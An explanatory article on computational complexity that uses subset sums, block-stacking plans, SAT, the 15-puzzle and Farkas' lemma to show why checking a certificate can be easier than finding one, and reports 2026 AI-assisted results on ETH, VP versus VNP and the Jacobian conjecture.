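# Checking a solution and finding one: why short proofs can exist for problems a system cannot solve

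## What does it mean to check an answer rather than find one?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem requires. It treats finding a solution and checking a proposed one as separate tasks, and the time and memory they require can differ enormously. In their draft textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) compare the difference to a crossword, which is much harder to solve from scratch than to check once someone else has filled it in. The distinction matters wherever one party produces an answer and another has to decide whether to accept it, as when a referee reads a mathematician's proof or an engineer reviews an AI system's plan.

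Suppose we want to choose some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58, 66, 79 and 95 so that they sum to 149. Each number is either included or left out, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible subsets, counting the empty one. A blind search may have to try a large share of them. Checking the answer 23, 47 and 79 takes two additions, 23 + 47 = 70 and 70 + 79 = 149.

A hundred numbers have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. A computer testing a billion subsets every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all, while checking one proposed subset takes at most 99 additions. In *P vs NP*, a page for general readers, the Clay Mathematics Institute describes a similar task of choosing 100 students and says that no future civilization could build a computer able to try every combination. The institute also cautions that the apparent difficulty may only reflect a programmer's lack of ingenuity. The same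 caution applies here, since blind search is the crudest method available.

### Certificates and verifiers

The subset 23, 47, 79 is a certificate (sometimes called a "witness"), which is evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without solving the problem again. The verifier is the procedure that reads the problem and the certificate, then accepts or rejects. It can be a computer program or a person following written steps.

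To make this exact, write x for the problem, here the eight numbers together with the target 149, and y for the proposed certificate. The verifier is a procedure V(x, y) that outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject. The notation |x| stands for the length of x in symbols. Goldreich (2005), in *On Teaching the Basics of Complexity Theory*, an essay for teachers of the subject, requires V to run in polynomial time (roughly, quickly; the exact definition comes below) and fixes a polynomial p that limits how long a certificate may be. V must then meet two conditions:

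- Completeness: if the true answer for x is yes, there is some y of length at most p(|x|) for which V(x, y) = 1.
- Soundness: if the true answer for x is no, then V(x, y) = 0 for every y.

For the sum problem, y can be a list of positions. The certificate "2, 4, 7" picks out the second, fourth and seventh numbers. V checks that every position is between 1 and 8 and that none is repeated, then adds the chosen numbers and compares the total with the target. The certificate is shorter than the problem, and checking it takes only a few comparisons and additions. A problem can have more than one certificate. V also accepts "2, 3, 8", because 23 + 31 + 95 = 149.

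Soundness depends on the check for repeated positions. No subset of the eight numbers sums to 148, but a verifier that skipped this check would accept "2, 3, 4, 4" for that target, because 23 + 31 + 47 + 47 = 148. Completeness can also fail. A verifier that accepted only subsets of one or two numbers would never approve a false claim, but it would reject every valid certificate for 149, since both solutions use three numbers.

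Soundness has to hold no matter who supplies the certificate, so it covers every possible y, including one designed to deceive. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, a primer on more general kinds of proof, points out that a verifier who trusted the source would need no proof. Completeness requires only that a good certificate exists. Neither condition concerns how anyone obtains a certificate.

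The limit on length ensures, as Goldreich explains, that a search problem cannot be hard merely because the answer takes too long to write down. It also means that a machine can always find a certificate in principle, if one exists, by running V on every string up to the permitted length, though the number of such strings grows exponentially with that length.

### Polynomial time

*The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem, defines an algorithm as running in polynomial time if there is a fixed number k such that the algorithm stops within nᵏ + k steps on every input of n symbols. The limit applies even to the worst input of each length, so being fast on most inputs is not enough. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

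Theorists usually define "efficient" as running in polynomial time, though the definition is imperfect. As Cook observes, nobody could ever run a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps, even on an input of length 10. Other algorithms take time proportional to n³, but with a constant so large that they are useless in practice. Theorists keep the definition because it is robust. Switching between standard models of a computer typically at most cubes the running time, so polynomial time stays polynomial, and an efficient program that calls another efficient program remains efficient.

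Length here means the number of symbols, so the size of the numbers matters in the sum problem. When they are as small as those above, we can solve the problem quickly by making a table of every total up to 149 that some subset can reach. The same method works for a hundred small numbers. If each of the hundred numbers has thirty digits, the problem still fits on a page or two, at about 3,000 digits, but the table would need something like 10³⁰ rows. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in polynomial time.

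P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a sound and complete verifier can check in polynomial time. The XRDS magazine article *Invitation to Complexity Theory* (2012) describes P as covering claims that one can efficiently verify from scratch, and NP as covering claims that one can efficiently verify with the help of a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

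### Deciding and searching

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Is there a subset that sums to 149?" The corresponding search problem is to find such a subset or report that none exists. P and NP are classes of decision problems, although people usually want the solution itself.

For the sum problem, finding a solution is not much harder than deciding whether one exists. Suppose a machine can only answer yes or no when asked whether a given list of numbers can reach a given total, and it has already confirmed that the eight numbers can reach 149. The next question is whether they can do so without 14. The answer is yes, so 14 can be dropped. The remaining numbers cannot reach 149 without 23, so 23 must be part of the solution, and the others have to supply 126. They can do that without 31, which is dropped, but not without 47, which is kept and leaves 79 to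 find. Three more questions show that 58 and 66 can be dropped but 79 cannot. Seven questions after the initial yes, the machine's answers have identified 23, 47 and 79 as a solution, although it never named a subset. Arora and Barak prove more generally that if P equals NP, so that every decision problem in NP has an efficient algorithm, then efficient algorithms can produce the certificates too.

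That result applies to the class as a whole, but individual problems can behave differently. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers) without finding its factors. Cook notes that the search problem of finding them is equivalent to factoring integers, which researchers think is unlikely to have a polynomial-time algorithm, and that such an algorithm would break the widely used RSA encryption scheme.

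### When the answer is no

Return to the target 148, which no subset of the eight numbers reaches. What could one person hand to another to prove it?

One subset that misses the target does not prove that every subset misses it. The numbers 14 and 23 sum to 37, so they miss both 148 and 149, yet another subset reaches 149. A verifier that accepted one failed attempt as proof of impossibility would be unsound. Arora and Barak report that students make this mistake with logical formulas, taking one assignment of true and false that fails to satisfy a formula as proof that none can. Goldreich's popular article *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (2025), which shares its title with the earlier primer, draws the same contrast with systems of equations. One set of whole-number values that satisfies a system proves that it has a solution, but no single set of values can prove that it has none.

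For eight numbers, a list of all 256 subsets and their totals would be a sound and practical proof. For a hundred numbers, the list would have about 10³⁰ lines, far past any polynomial limit on length, and reading it would mean repeating the entire search.

Some shortcuts reduce the number of subsets to check. Any five of the eight numbers sum to at least 14 + 23 + 31 + 47 + 58 = 173, so only subsets of up to four numbers could reach 148. This rules out 93 subsets and leaves 163. Another list might allow a one-line proof. For example, if every number were even, no subset could sum to an odd target. But a certificate system has to be complete, meaning that it covers every list and every unreachable target, and nobody has found a form of short certificate that does this.

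The difference arises because a yes answer means that at least one subset hits the target, so one such subset is enough to prove it, while a no answer means that every subset misses. The class coNP consists of yes-or-no problems whose no answers have short, quickly checked certificates. "Do all subsets miss the target?" belongs to coNP because a subset that hits the target certifies a no answer. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, no general scheme can provide short certificates for unreachable sums.

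Some problems have short certificates for both yes and no answers, but this does not by itself make the answers easy to find. Cook gives the example of deciding whether a number b has a divisor larger than 1 and smaller than a. For b = 221 and a = 15, the answer is yes, and the certificate is 13. For b = 221 and a = 13, the answer is no, and the certificate is the full factorization, 13 × 17. The verifier multiplies the factors, confirms in polynomial time that both are prime, and checks that neither is less than 13. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, yet Cook considers it unlikely to be in P.

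### Plans as certificates

In a planning problem, a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. An action changes one state into another, and the rules specify which actions are possible in each state. A plan is a sequence of actions, and a goal is reachable if some plan leads from the start state to a state that meets the goal.

Three blocks, A, B and C, are enough to show how this works. At the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each action moves one block, either to the table or onto another block. The rules require that the moving block has nothing on top of it, and that a block receiving it has nothing on top either. Here is a plan of three actions, with what a verifier has to confirm at each step:

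| Step | Action | Condition to confirm | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move C to the table | Nothing is on C | A, B and C on the table |
| 2 | Move B onto C | Nothing is on B or C | B on C; A and C on the table |
| 3 | Move A onto B | Nothing is on A or B | A on B, B on C, C on the table |

To check any plan, a verifier begins with the start state and goes through the actions in order. If the rules do not permit an action in the current state, it rejects the plan. Otherwise, it works out the next state and continues. After the last action, it checks whether the state meets the goal. The verifier needs to track only one state at a time and does not need the planner's reasons for choosing the actions.

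Both questions are necessary. The plan "move A onto B, then B onto C" fails at the first move, because C is on A. "Move C to the table, then A onto B" breaks no rule, but it ends with B on the table instead of on C, so the verifier rejects it at the last test.

A plan is a path through a network whose points are states and whose links are actions. Slides for a Boston University course on the theory of computation (2026) explain how to check that a path begins at the right point, ends at the right point and has a link at every step. Finding a path is also easy when the whole network is written out, and Arora and Barak list this problem among those in P. However, a planning task usually comes as a short description from which the network would have to be built. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million, though the description is barely longer. Stacking blocks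 is still easy, because unstacking everything and then building the tower from the bottom up always works, but many planning tasks have no such recipe.

The time needed to check a plan grows with the number of actions in it. A plan is therefore a certificate in the formal sense only if its length is polynomial in the length of the task's description, and some planning tasks require longer plans.

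Rejecting a plan shows only that the plan is faulty. The two bad plans above fail even though the goal can be reached in three moves. To show that a goal is unreachable, one has to rule out every sequence of actions, and these sequences have no maximum length because a block can be moved back and forth forever.

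## Why can an answer be easy to check and hard to find?

Completeness guarantees only that each problem with a yes answer has some certificate, possibly a different one each time. A solver has to do more, because one procedure must produce a valid certificate for every problem of the same kind. Call each particular problem an instance, such as the eight numbers with the target 149. With V again as the verifier, the two conditions are:

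- Certificates exist: for every instance x whose answer is yes, there is a y such that V(x, y) = 1.
- A solver exists: there is an algorithm A such that, for every instance x whose answer is yes, V(x, A(x)) = 1.

The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Every lock in a city has a key, but that does not mean one machine can look at any lock and cut its key. If time did not matter, A could try every possible answer. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has an A that runs in polynomial time.

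### Hardness belongs to families of problems

The difference between finding an answer and checking it disappears for a single instance. The program "print 2, 4, 7" immediately solves the sum problem for 149, but it is useless for any other list. Whenever an instance has a short certificate, some short program prints it, even if nobody knows which one. A table of answers does the same for a million instances. Polynomial time describes how running time grows with input length, so the term is meaningful only for an infinite family of inputs.

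The sum problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, then every polynomial-time algorithm for the sum problem fails on infinitely many instances. (If one failed on only finitely many, a programmer could put the answers to those in a table and have an algorithm that never fails.) But different algorithms can fail on different instances, and we could not infer which ones from P ≠ NP alone. A claim that a particular system cannot solve a particular instance therefore needs evidence about that system, which complexity theory alone cannot provide.

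The Jacobian conjecture is a recent example of one long-missing answer. It concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that another map of the same kind can always undo such a map if it passes a test on its derivatives: its Jacobian determinant has to be a constant other than zero. According to CzechCrunch's *Další důkaz, jak AI překonává lidský mozek* (2026), nobody managed to prove or refute this for 87 years. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician with ties to the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with its language model Claude Fable 5. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

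- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that the map sends the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer but is routine algebra. The mathematician Abhishek Saha remarked that trying everything would not have worked, so some insight must have gone into the search. Until July, every attempt had failed, which was good evidence that the counterexample was hard to find, but no theorem implied that the next attempt would fail too.

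### From yes-or-no answers to a solution

The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The formula consists of clauses, and each clause lists conditions of which at least one must hold. In 3-SAT no clause has more than three conditions. Here is a small example with the variables a, b and c:

1. a or b or c
2. not a, or b
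3. not b, or c
4. not a, or not c

Suppose a machine reports only whether a formula can be satisfied, and it reports that this one can. We set a to true and ask again. The answer is no, because clause 2 then forces b to be true, clause 3 forces c to be true, and clause 4 fails. So a must be false. With a false, we set b to true and get a yes, then keep b true, set c to true, and get another yes. After four questions, we have a satisfying assignment in which a is false and b and c are true. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, because fixing a variable always leaves a smaller formula of the same kind.

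This procedure, like the one for sums in the previous section, depends on a machine that is much stronger than a verifier. Given a partial assignment, the machine can determine whether any way of filling in the rest would work, so a fast version of it would give us a fast solver. A verifier, however fast, can check only complete assignments. If it rejects "true, true, true", we still don't know which variable to change, and if a formula with n variables has only one solution, the verifier may reject 2ⁿ − 1 assignments before accepting one.

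Running the verifier on the final assignment still prevents us from accepting a false solution if the machine makes mistakes. It can't catch a wrong "no" to the opening question, because there is then no assignment to check.

Without such a machine, a solver has to search through possible assignments. Lecture notes from MIT describe a simple method that takes the shortest clause and tries every setting of its variables that satisfies it. A clause's three variables have eight possible settings, and seven of them satisfy it. For n variables, the method therefore explores at most 7^(n/3) branches, or about 1.91ⁿ. For 100 variables, that is about 10²⁸ branches instead of 10³⁰ assignments, which is far fewer but still too many to search.

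### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to turn any verifier into a solver. Run every possible program on the instance, a little at a time, and pass each program's output to the verifier until it accepts one.

Short programs get more time than long ones. In round k, the search runs each program of length ℓ ≤ k bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total for the round below 2ᵏ steps. If some program of length ℓ would print a valid certificate in t steps, including the time to check it, it gets those t steps in the first round for which 2^(k−ℓ) is at least t. By then the search has run fewer than 4 · 2^ℓ · t total steps.

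The factor 4 · 2^ℓ depends on the program, not the instance. As instances grow, universal search is therefore as fast as the best possible solver, up to a constant factor. If P = NP, we already have an algorithm that finds a solution to every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, even though nobody has identified which of the programs it runs is the fast solver. The search can run useless or misleading programs because soundness ensures that it never outputs a wrong certificate.

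The constant makes the method useless in practice. For a solver only 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, 2^ℓ is roughly 10³⁰¹. Trivial programs that print a single answer don't avoid this problem. Specifying one subset of a hundred numbers generally takes about 100 bits, so universal search needs something like 2¹⁰⁰ steps to reach the right one, as many as blind search. If no certificate exists, universal search runs forever.

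### Building a problem backwards from its solution

Someone can also have a certificate without having searched for it. To make a sum problem, a person can write down a hundred random thirty-digit numbers, flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it, add up the chosen ones, and publish the list and the total. This takes a few minutes of arithmetic, and that person already knows a solution that everyone else has to look for. Researchers call such a problem a planted instance.

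Planning problems work the same way. Someone who scrambles a solved Rubik's cube with 25 turns and writes each one down can solve it by undoing the turns in reverse order. This gives them a valid plan, even though they may have no idea how to solve a cube that somebody else has scrambled. Creating a hard problem together with its solution is therefore no evidence that a person can solve such problems, but it does let them set tests they could not pass.

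A one-way function formalizes this asymmetry. It is a function f that can be computed in polynomial time but is hard to reverse. If an input x is chosen at random and only f(x) is revealed, any polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, has a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. "Negligible" means that for every fixed k, the chance is below 1/nᵏ once the input length n is large enough. No one has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, P ≠ NP, because a candidate input can be checked by computing f, and if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could then find one.

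Planting a solution does not by itself make an instance hard. Suppose we choose a secret assignment, write random three-variable clauses, and keep only those the assignment satisfies. For any three variables, this leaves seven of the eight ways to place the word "not". A given variable appears in the form that agrees with its secret value in four of those seven, and in the opposite form in three. With enough clauses, an attacker can recover the assignment by counting how often each variable appears with and without "not".

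Multiplication is the textbook candidate for a one-way function. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* explains that the common version of RSA encryption uses a public number of about 617 digits, which the key's owner makes by multiplying two secret primes. The owner chose the primes and so knows the factors.

Factoring has become a less certain example since late November 2026, when rumours spread that AI laboratories had found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the rumours grew partly out of a blog comment by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, which he later struck out. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was virtually certain the laboratories had important unpublished results on breaking codes,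 but much less confident about what they were.

The published results do not confirm the rumours about RSA. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's paper of 30 November concerns newer encryption schemes, not RSA. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that Google's factoring results of 25 November are subexponential and do not break RSA. Even a polynomial-time factoring algorithm could leave RSA safe in practice. IlSoftware.it calculates that an algorithm taking n¹⁰ steps on an n-bit number would need about 41 million years for a 2,048-bit key, at a billion billion steps per second. As of early December, no published algorithm contradicts the assumption that factoring is hard.

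### Worst cases and typical cases

Polynomial time limits the running time on the worst instance of each length, so an NP-complete problem can have many easy instances even if P ≠ NP. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said in an interview carried by Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve SAT all the time in practice, for example to verify other systems. But SAT programs still take exponential time on some practical instances, according to the MIT notes.

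Large instances can also be solved with sustained effort. The travelling salesman problem is to decide whether a round trip through a set of places exists within a given length, and it is NP-complete. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Fourteen months later, after computation equal to about 85 years on one processor, researchers had ruled out any shorter tour. It had been easy from the start to check that Helsgaun's tour visits every place and to add up its length. We can infer little from the researchers' success about how hard another map of the same size would be to solve.

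Cryptography needs a stronger kind of hardness, because a code that is hard to break for only a few keys leaves most users unprotected. A problem is hard on average if some efficient procedure generates random instances on which every polynomial-time algorithm fails a substantial share of the time. A one-way function must also generate hard instances together with their solutions.

A proof that P ≠ NP would establish a gap between checking and finding solutions in the worst case, but the problems people meet in practice might still be easy. Such a proof alone would leave open two of the possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo named in 1995. In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but no one can efficiently generate them, so they hardly matter. In Pessiland, typical instances are hard but one-way functions do not exist, so people would meet problems they could not solve, yet be unable to create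 hard problems with solutions they already know.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP leaves open how slow the best algorithm has to be. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables within about 2^(δn) steps. Better algorithms might reduce δ, but never to zero. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but P and NP may still differ if ETH is false.

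*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that the constant in ETH must be the same for every algorithm, so a separate algorithm for each value of δ would be enough to refute it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed something stronger, that one of its models had found a single algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

The laboratories' papers are OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of both algorithms as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), where the O allows for a constant multiple. Both algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero.

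The table compares this exponent with the exponents for trying every assignment and for a polynomial algorithm. An entry of k means 2^k steps. The table uses base-2 logarithms and sets the unknown constant to 1, which makes the new algorithms look faster than they are.

| Variables (n) | Trying every assignment | New bound | An n³ algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | n | n | 48 |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | n | 0.75n | 192 |
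| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | n | 0.5n | 768 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | n | 0.31n | 3,072 |

As n grows, the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, which refutes ETH. But the exponent falls to n/2 only at about 10⁷⁷ variables, when the algorithm still needs 2 to the power 2²⁵⁵ steps. For P = NP, the exponent would have to fall to a constant multiple of log n. A subexponential algorithm of this kind makes finding a solution slightly faster, while checking one still takes only a single pass through the formula.

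With realistic constants, the improvement appears only at much larger input sizes. Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's method converts the formula into a sum over a network, rewrites that sum as a combination of simpler sums, merges groups of nodes and repeats. Each repetition squares the number of nodes but reduces the exponent by only a constant factor.

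Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's proved bound for general 3-SAT beats the best earlier algorithms only above 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables. His refinements lower this to 2 to the power 8.6 billion. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. His paper is a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's models, so the exact figures deserve caution. He notes that both laboratories state plainly in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run, so there is no dispute about practical use.

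Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to derive hundreds of results about how slow other algorithms must be. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. That hypothesis rules out algorithms with exponents such as L^0.99 or L^0.9, where L is the length of the formula, and the new algorithms do not come close to either.

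It is also unclear whether the speed-up carries over to every other hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must form one connected piece of a network. For a network of n points, the natural translation into SAT uses on the order of n log n variables, which makes the new bound worse than 2ⁿ.

Independent confirmation was still incomplete in the autumn. Enter.co reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, agreed to examine the work, and OpenAI agreed to give them its raw data. The three wrote that their participation "should not be taken as certification" (translated from the Spanish report). According to Eurasia Review, the University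 of California San Diego described an examination they were helping to run on 19 November. Eurasia Review also mentions a separate argument against ETH in a preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass dated 25 November. Brunner and colleagues already write of ETH as false, while *Monotone Local Search* refers more carefully to claimed refutations.

### VP, VNP and the state of P versus NP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to calculate certain polynomials. The main example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, and the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. For n rows, both combine all n! products that take one entry from each row and each column. The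 minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only about n³ operations. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports two lower bounds on the number of operations needed to compute the permanent. Anthropic's proof gives exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω allows a constant factor in the exponent, and OpenAI's gives the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. With the constant set to 1, Anthropic's bound equals n raised to the cube root of log n, so it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. It is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

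Both laboratories published Lean versions of their proofs. Root.cz (2026) reports that three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's version, but that no one had yet documented a full review by human mathematicians.

P versus NP remains open after these proofs because it concerns different tasks and different machines. Suppose the table records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The permanent counts the ways to give every worker a suitable job. Deciding whether there is at least one way is a problem in P, so deciding whether a solution exists can be easy even when counting the solutions is hard. The lower bounds also apply only to calculations built from additions and multiplications, whereas an ordinary program can compare numbers, look at individual digits and choose its next step accordingly.

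Another recent claim concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates and much closer to ordinary computers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Williams and Or Zamir noticed an unadvertised result in an OpenAI preprint of 24 November. If the result is correct, a circuit that tests whether a list of n items contains a repetition needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some constant a above 0. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were at most a constant multiple of n. Nobody has yet reviewed the proof. Showing P ≠ NP in this way would require proving that a problem in NP needs more gates than any polynomial allows, but n(log n)ᵃ is less than even n² for large n.

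Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A day later, after reading OpenAI's further lower bounds, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". These are one expert's impressions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the problem as unsolved. The belief that finding is harder than checking still rests on decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms, and the October results give reason for caution about treating such failures as evidence.

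## How can a short proof show that a goal cannot be reached?

To prove that a goal is unreachable, we must show that no sequence of actions, however long, reaches it. We usually do this by finding a property that the starting state has, every action preserves, and the goal lacks.

### The 15-puzzle

The 15-puzzle is a 4 × 4 tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one blank square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank, so the tile and the blank trade places. Suppose the blank is in the bottom right corner and the tiles are in order, except that 14 and 15 are swapped. Can any sequence of moves put all the tiles in order and return the blank to its corner?

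Two numbers are enough to answer this. The first is the number of pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one when the tray is read row by row, with the blank counted as 16. The second is the number of squares, across and down, between the blank and the bottom right corner. At the start, only 15 and 14 are out of order and the blank is already in its corner, so the numbers are 1 and 0, and their sum is 1. In the goal position, both numbers are 0.

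Each move changes both numbers by an odd amount. The blank moves one square, so its distance from the corner changes by 1. In reading order, the blank swaps places with a tile, which reverses that pair and changes the first count by 1. For each number between them, the swap also reverses its pair with the blank and its pair with the tile, which together change the count by −2, 0 or 2. The total change in the count is therefore odd.

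Two odd changes add up to an even one, so a sum that starts odd stays odd. Sliding tile 12 down into the corner, for example, gives 8 pairs out of order and a distance of 1, for a sum of 9. The goal has an even sum, so no sequence of moves reaches it.

A search would have to visit every position that can be reached from the start, which is exactly half of the 16! arrangements, or about 10¹³. At a million positions per second, this would take about four months. On a 5 × 5 tray with the last two tiles swapped, the search would have to visit about 8 × 10²⁴ positions, which would take some 250 million years at a billion per second. The proof for the larger tray is the same length and differs only in treating the blank as 25 instead of 16.

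If the start and the goal both had even sums, this alone would not prove that the goal can be reached from the start. In the 15-puzzle it always can, but proving that requires a separate argument.

### Inductive sets

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, turned this kind of argument into a general certificate for planning tasks. The certificate is an inductive set, which is a set of states that meets three conditions:

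- Start: the set contains the start state.
- Closure: every action that the rules allow in a state of the set leads to another state of the set.
- Goal: the set contains no goal state.

In the 15-puzzle, the positions with an odd sum form such a set. To see why the conditions make the goal unreachable, suppose some plan reached it. The plan starts inside the set, and by closure every later state is also inside. The last state would then be a goal state inside the set, which contradicts the goal condition. The argument doesn't depend on the plan's length, so it covers all plans.

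The certificates are also complete, because whenever a goal is unreachable, the set of all states reachable from the start meets the three conditions. But that set may be enormous, and a useful certificate is often an even larger set with a simpler description.

Suppose we have a 6-litre jug, a 9-litre jug and a tap, and want exactly 4 litres in one of the jugs. We can fill a jug, empty it, or pour from one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Consider the set of states in which both jugs hold a multiple of 3 litres. The starting state is in this set because both jugs are empty and 0 is a multiple of 3. Filling a jug gives 6 or 9 litres, and emptying it gives 0. Pouring moves either everything in one jug or as much as the other has room for, and both amounts are multiples of 3. The goal is therefore unreachable, because no action leads out of this set and 4 is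 not a multiple of 3.

This set has 12 states, but the two with 3 litres in the small jug and either 3 or 6 in the large one never occur, because every action leaves at least one jug full or empty. Including them does no harm, and the set would be harder to describe without them.

A property can hold in every reachable state and still not work as a proof. For example, neither jug ever holds exactly 4 litres, but the set of all states with this property fails the closure condition. It contains the state with 6 litres in the small jug and 7 in the large one, and pouring 2 litres from the small jug into the large one leaves 4 in the small jug. A verifier would reject this set, even though the goal is unreachable. The proof needs a stronger property that also excludes this state, such as each jug holding a multiple of 3 litres.

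### When a verifier can check the set quickly

For the jugs, a verifier can go through all 12 states. A planning task with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so the certificate has to describe its set of states with a formula. Checking the start condition is usually easy because it involves a single state. To check closure, the verifier has to confirm that no allowed action leads from any state that satisfies the formula to one that does not.

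For an arbitrary formula, this may be as hard as the satisfiability problem. A short certificate would then be of little use, because the verifier might need exponential time to check it. Eriksson and colleagues therefore looked for ways of describing sets that keep the checks cheap. They proved that three formats allow a verifier to test all the conditions in time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate:

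- Binary decision diagrams are flowcharts that ask about one variable at a time, in a fixed order, and end in "in the set" or "not in the set".
- Horn formulas consist of clauses in which at most one condition appears without "not".
- 2-CNF formulas consist of clauses with at most two conditions.

The verifier tests closure one action at a time. It combines the set's formula with a formula that relates the variables before the action to those after it, then checks whether the set's formula must still hold afterwards. The three formats are not interchangeable, since some sets have a short Horn formula but no short decision diagram.

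All of them can express the certificate for the following example. A box is shut with its only key inside. Opening the box requires holding the key, and picking up the key requires the box to be open. The start belongs to the set of states in which the box is shut and nobody holds the key. Only opening the box or picking up the key could lead out of this set, and neither is possible in any of its states. The formula "not open and not held", which describes the set, is therefore enough to prove that the box stays shut, even in a warehouse with a thousand other objects.

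A program can find certificates of this kind by assuming that actions never make a fact false, then listing every fact that could become true. If the goal requires a fact outside that list, the formula "every fact outside the list is false" describes an inductive set. This method cannot prove that a 15-puzzle position is unsolvable, because if a tile still counts as being on every square it has left, every tile can reach every square.

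### Farkas' lemma and linear-programming duality

We can also prove impossibility for systems of inequalities, where there are no states or actions. Consider these three conditions on two numbers x and y:

- 2x + y ≥ 9
- x ≤ 3
- y ≤ 2

There are infinitely many pairs of numbers, so trying them one at a time would never show that none works. But if we double x ≤ 3 and add y ≤ 2, we get 2x + y ≤ 8. Together with 2x + y ≥ 9, this gives the false statement 9 ≤ 8. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 2 and 1, one for each inequality in the list. A verifier checks it by multiplying, adding and comparing two numbers.

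In general, we write every inequality with "≤", so that the system becomes Ax ≤ b, where x now stands for the whole list of unknowns, A is the table of coefficients and b is the list of right-hand sides. A certificate is a list of nonnegative multipliers u for which uᵀA = 0 and uᵀb < 0. This means that when we add up the multiplied inequalities, the unknowns cancel out and the right-hand side is negative. In the example, 2x + y ≥ 9 becomes −2x − y ≤ −9. The coefficients of x then add up to −2 + 2 = 0, those of y to −1 + 1 = 0, and the right-hand sides to −9 + 6 + 2 = −1, which gives the false inequality 0 ≤ −1.

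The method is sound because any solution to the original inequalities would also have to satisfy the false one. It is also complete, meaning that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. The Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas published this result, known as Farkas' lemma, in 1902.

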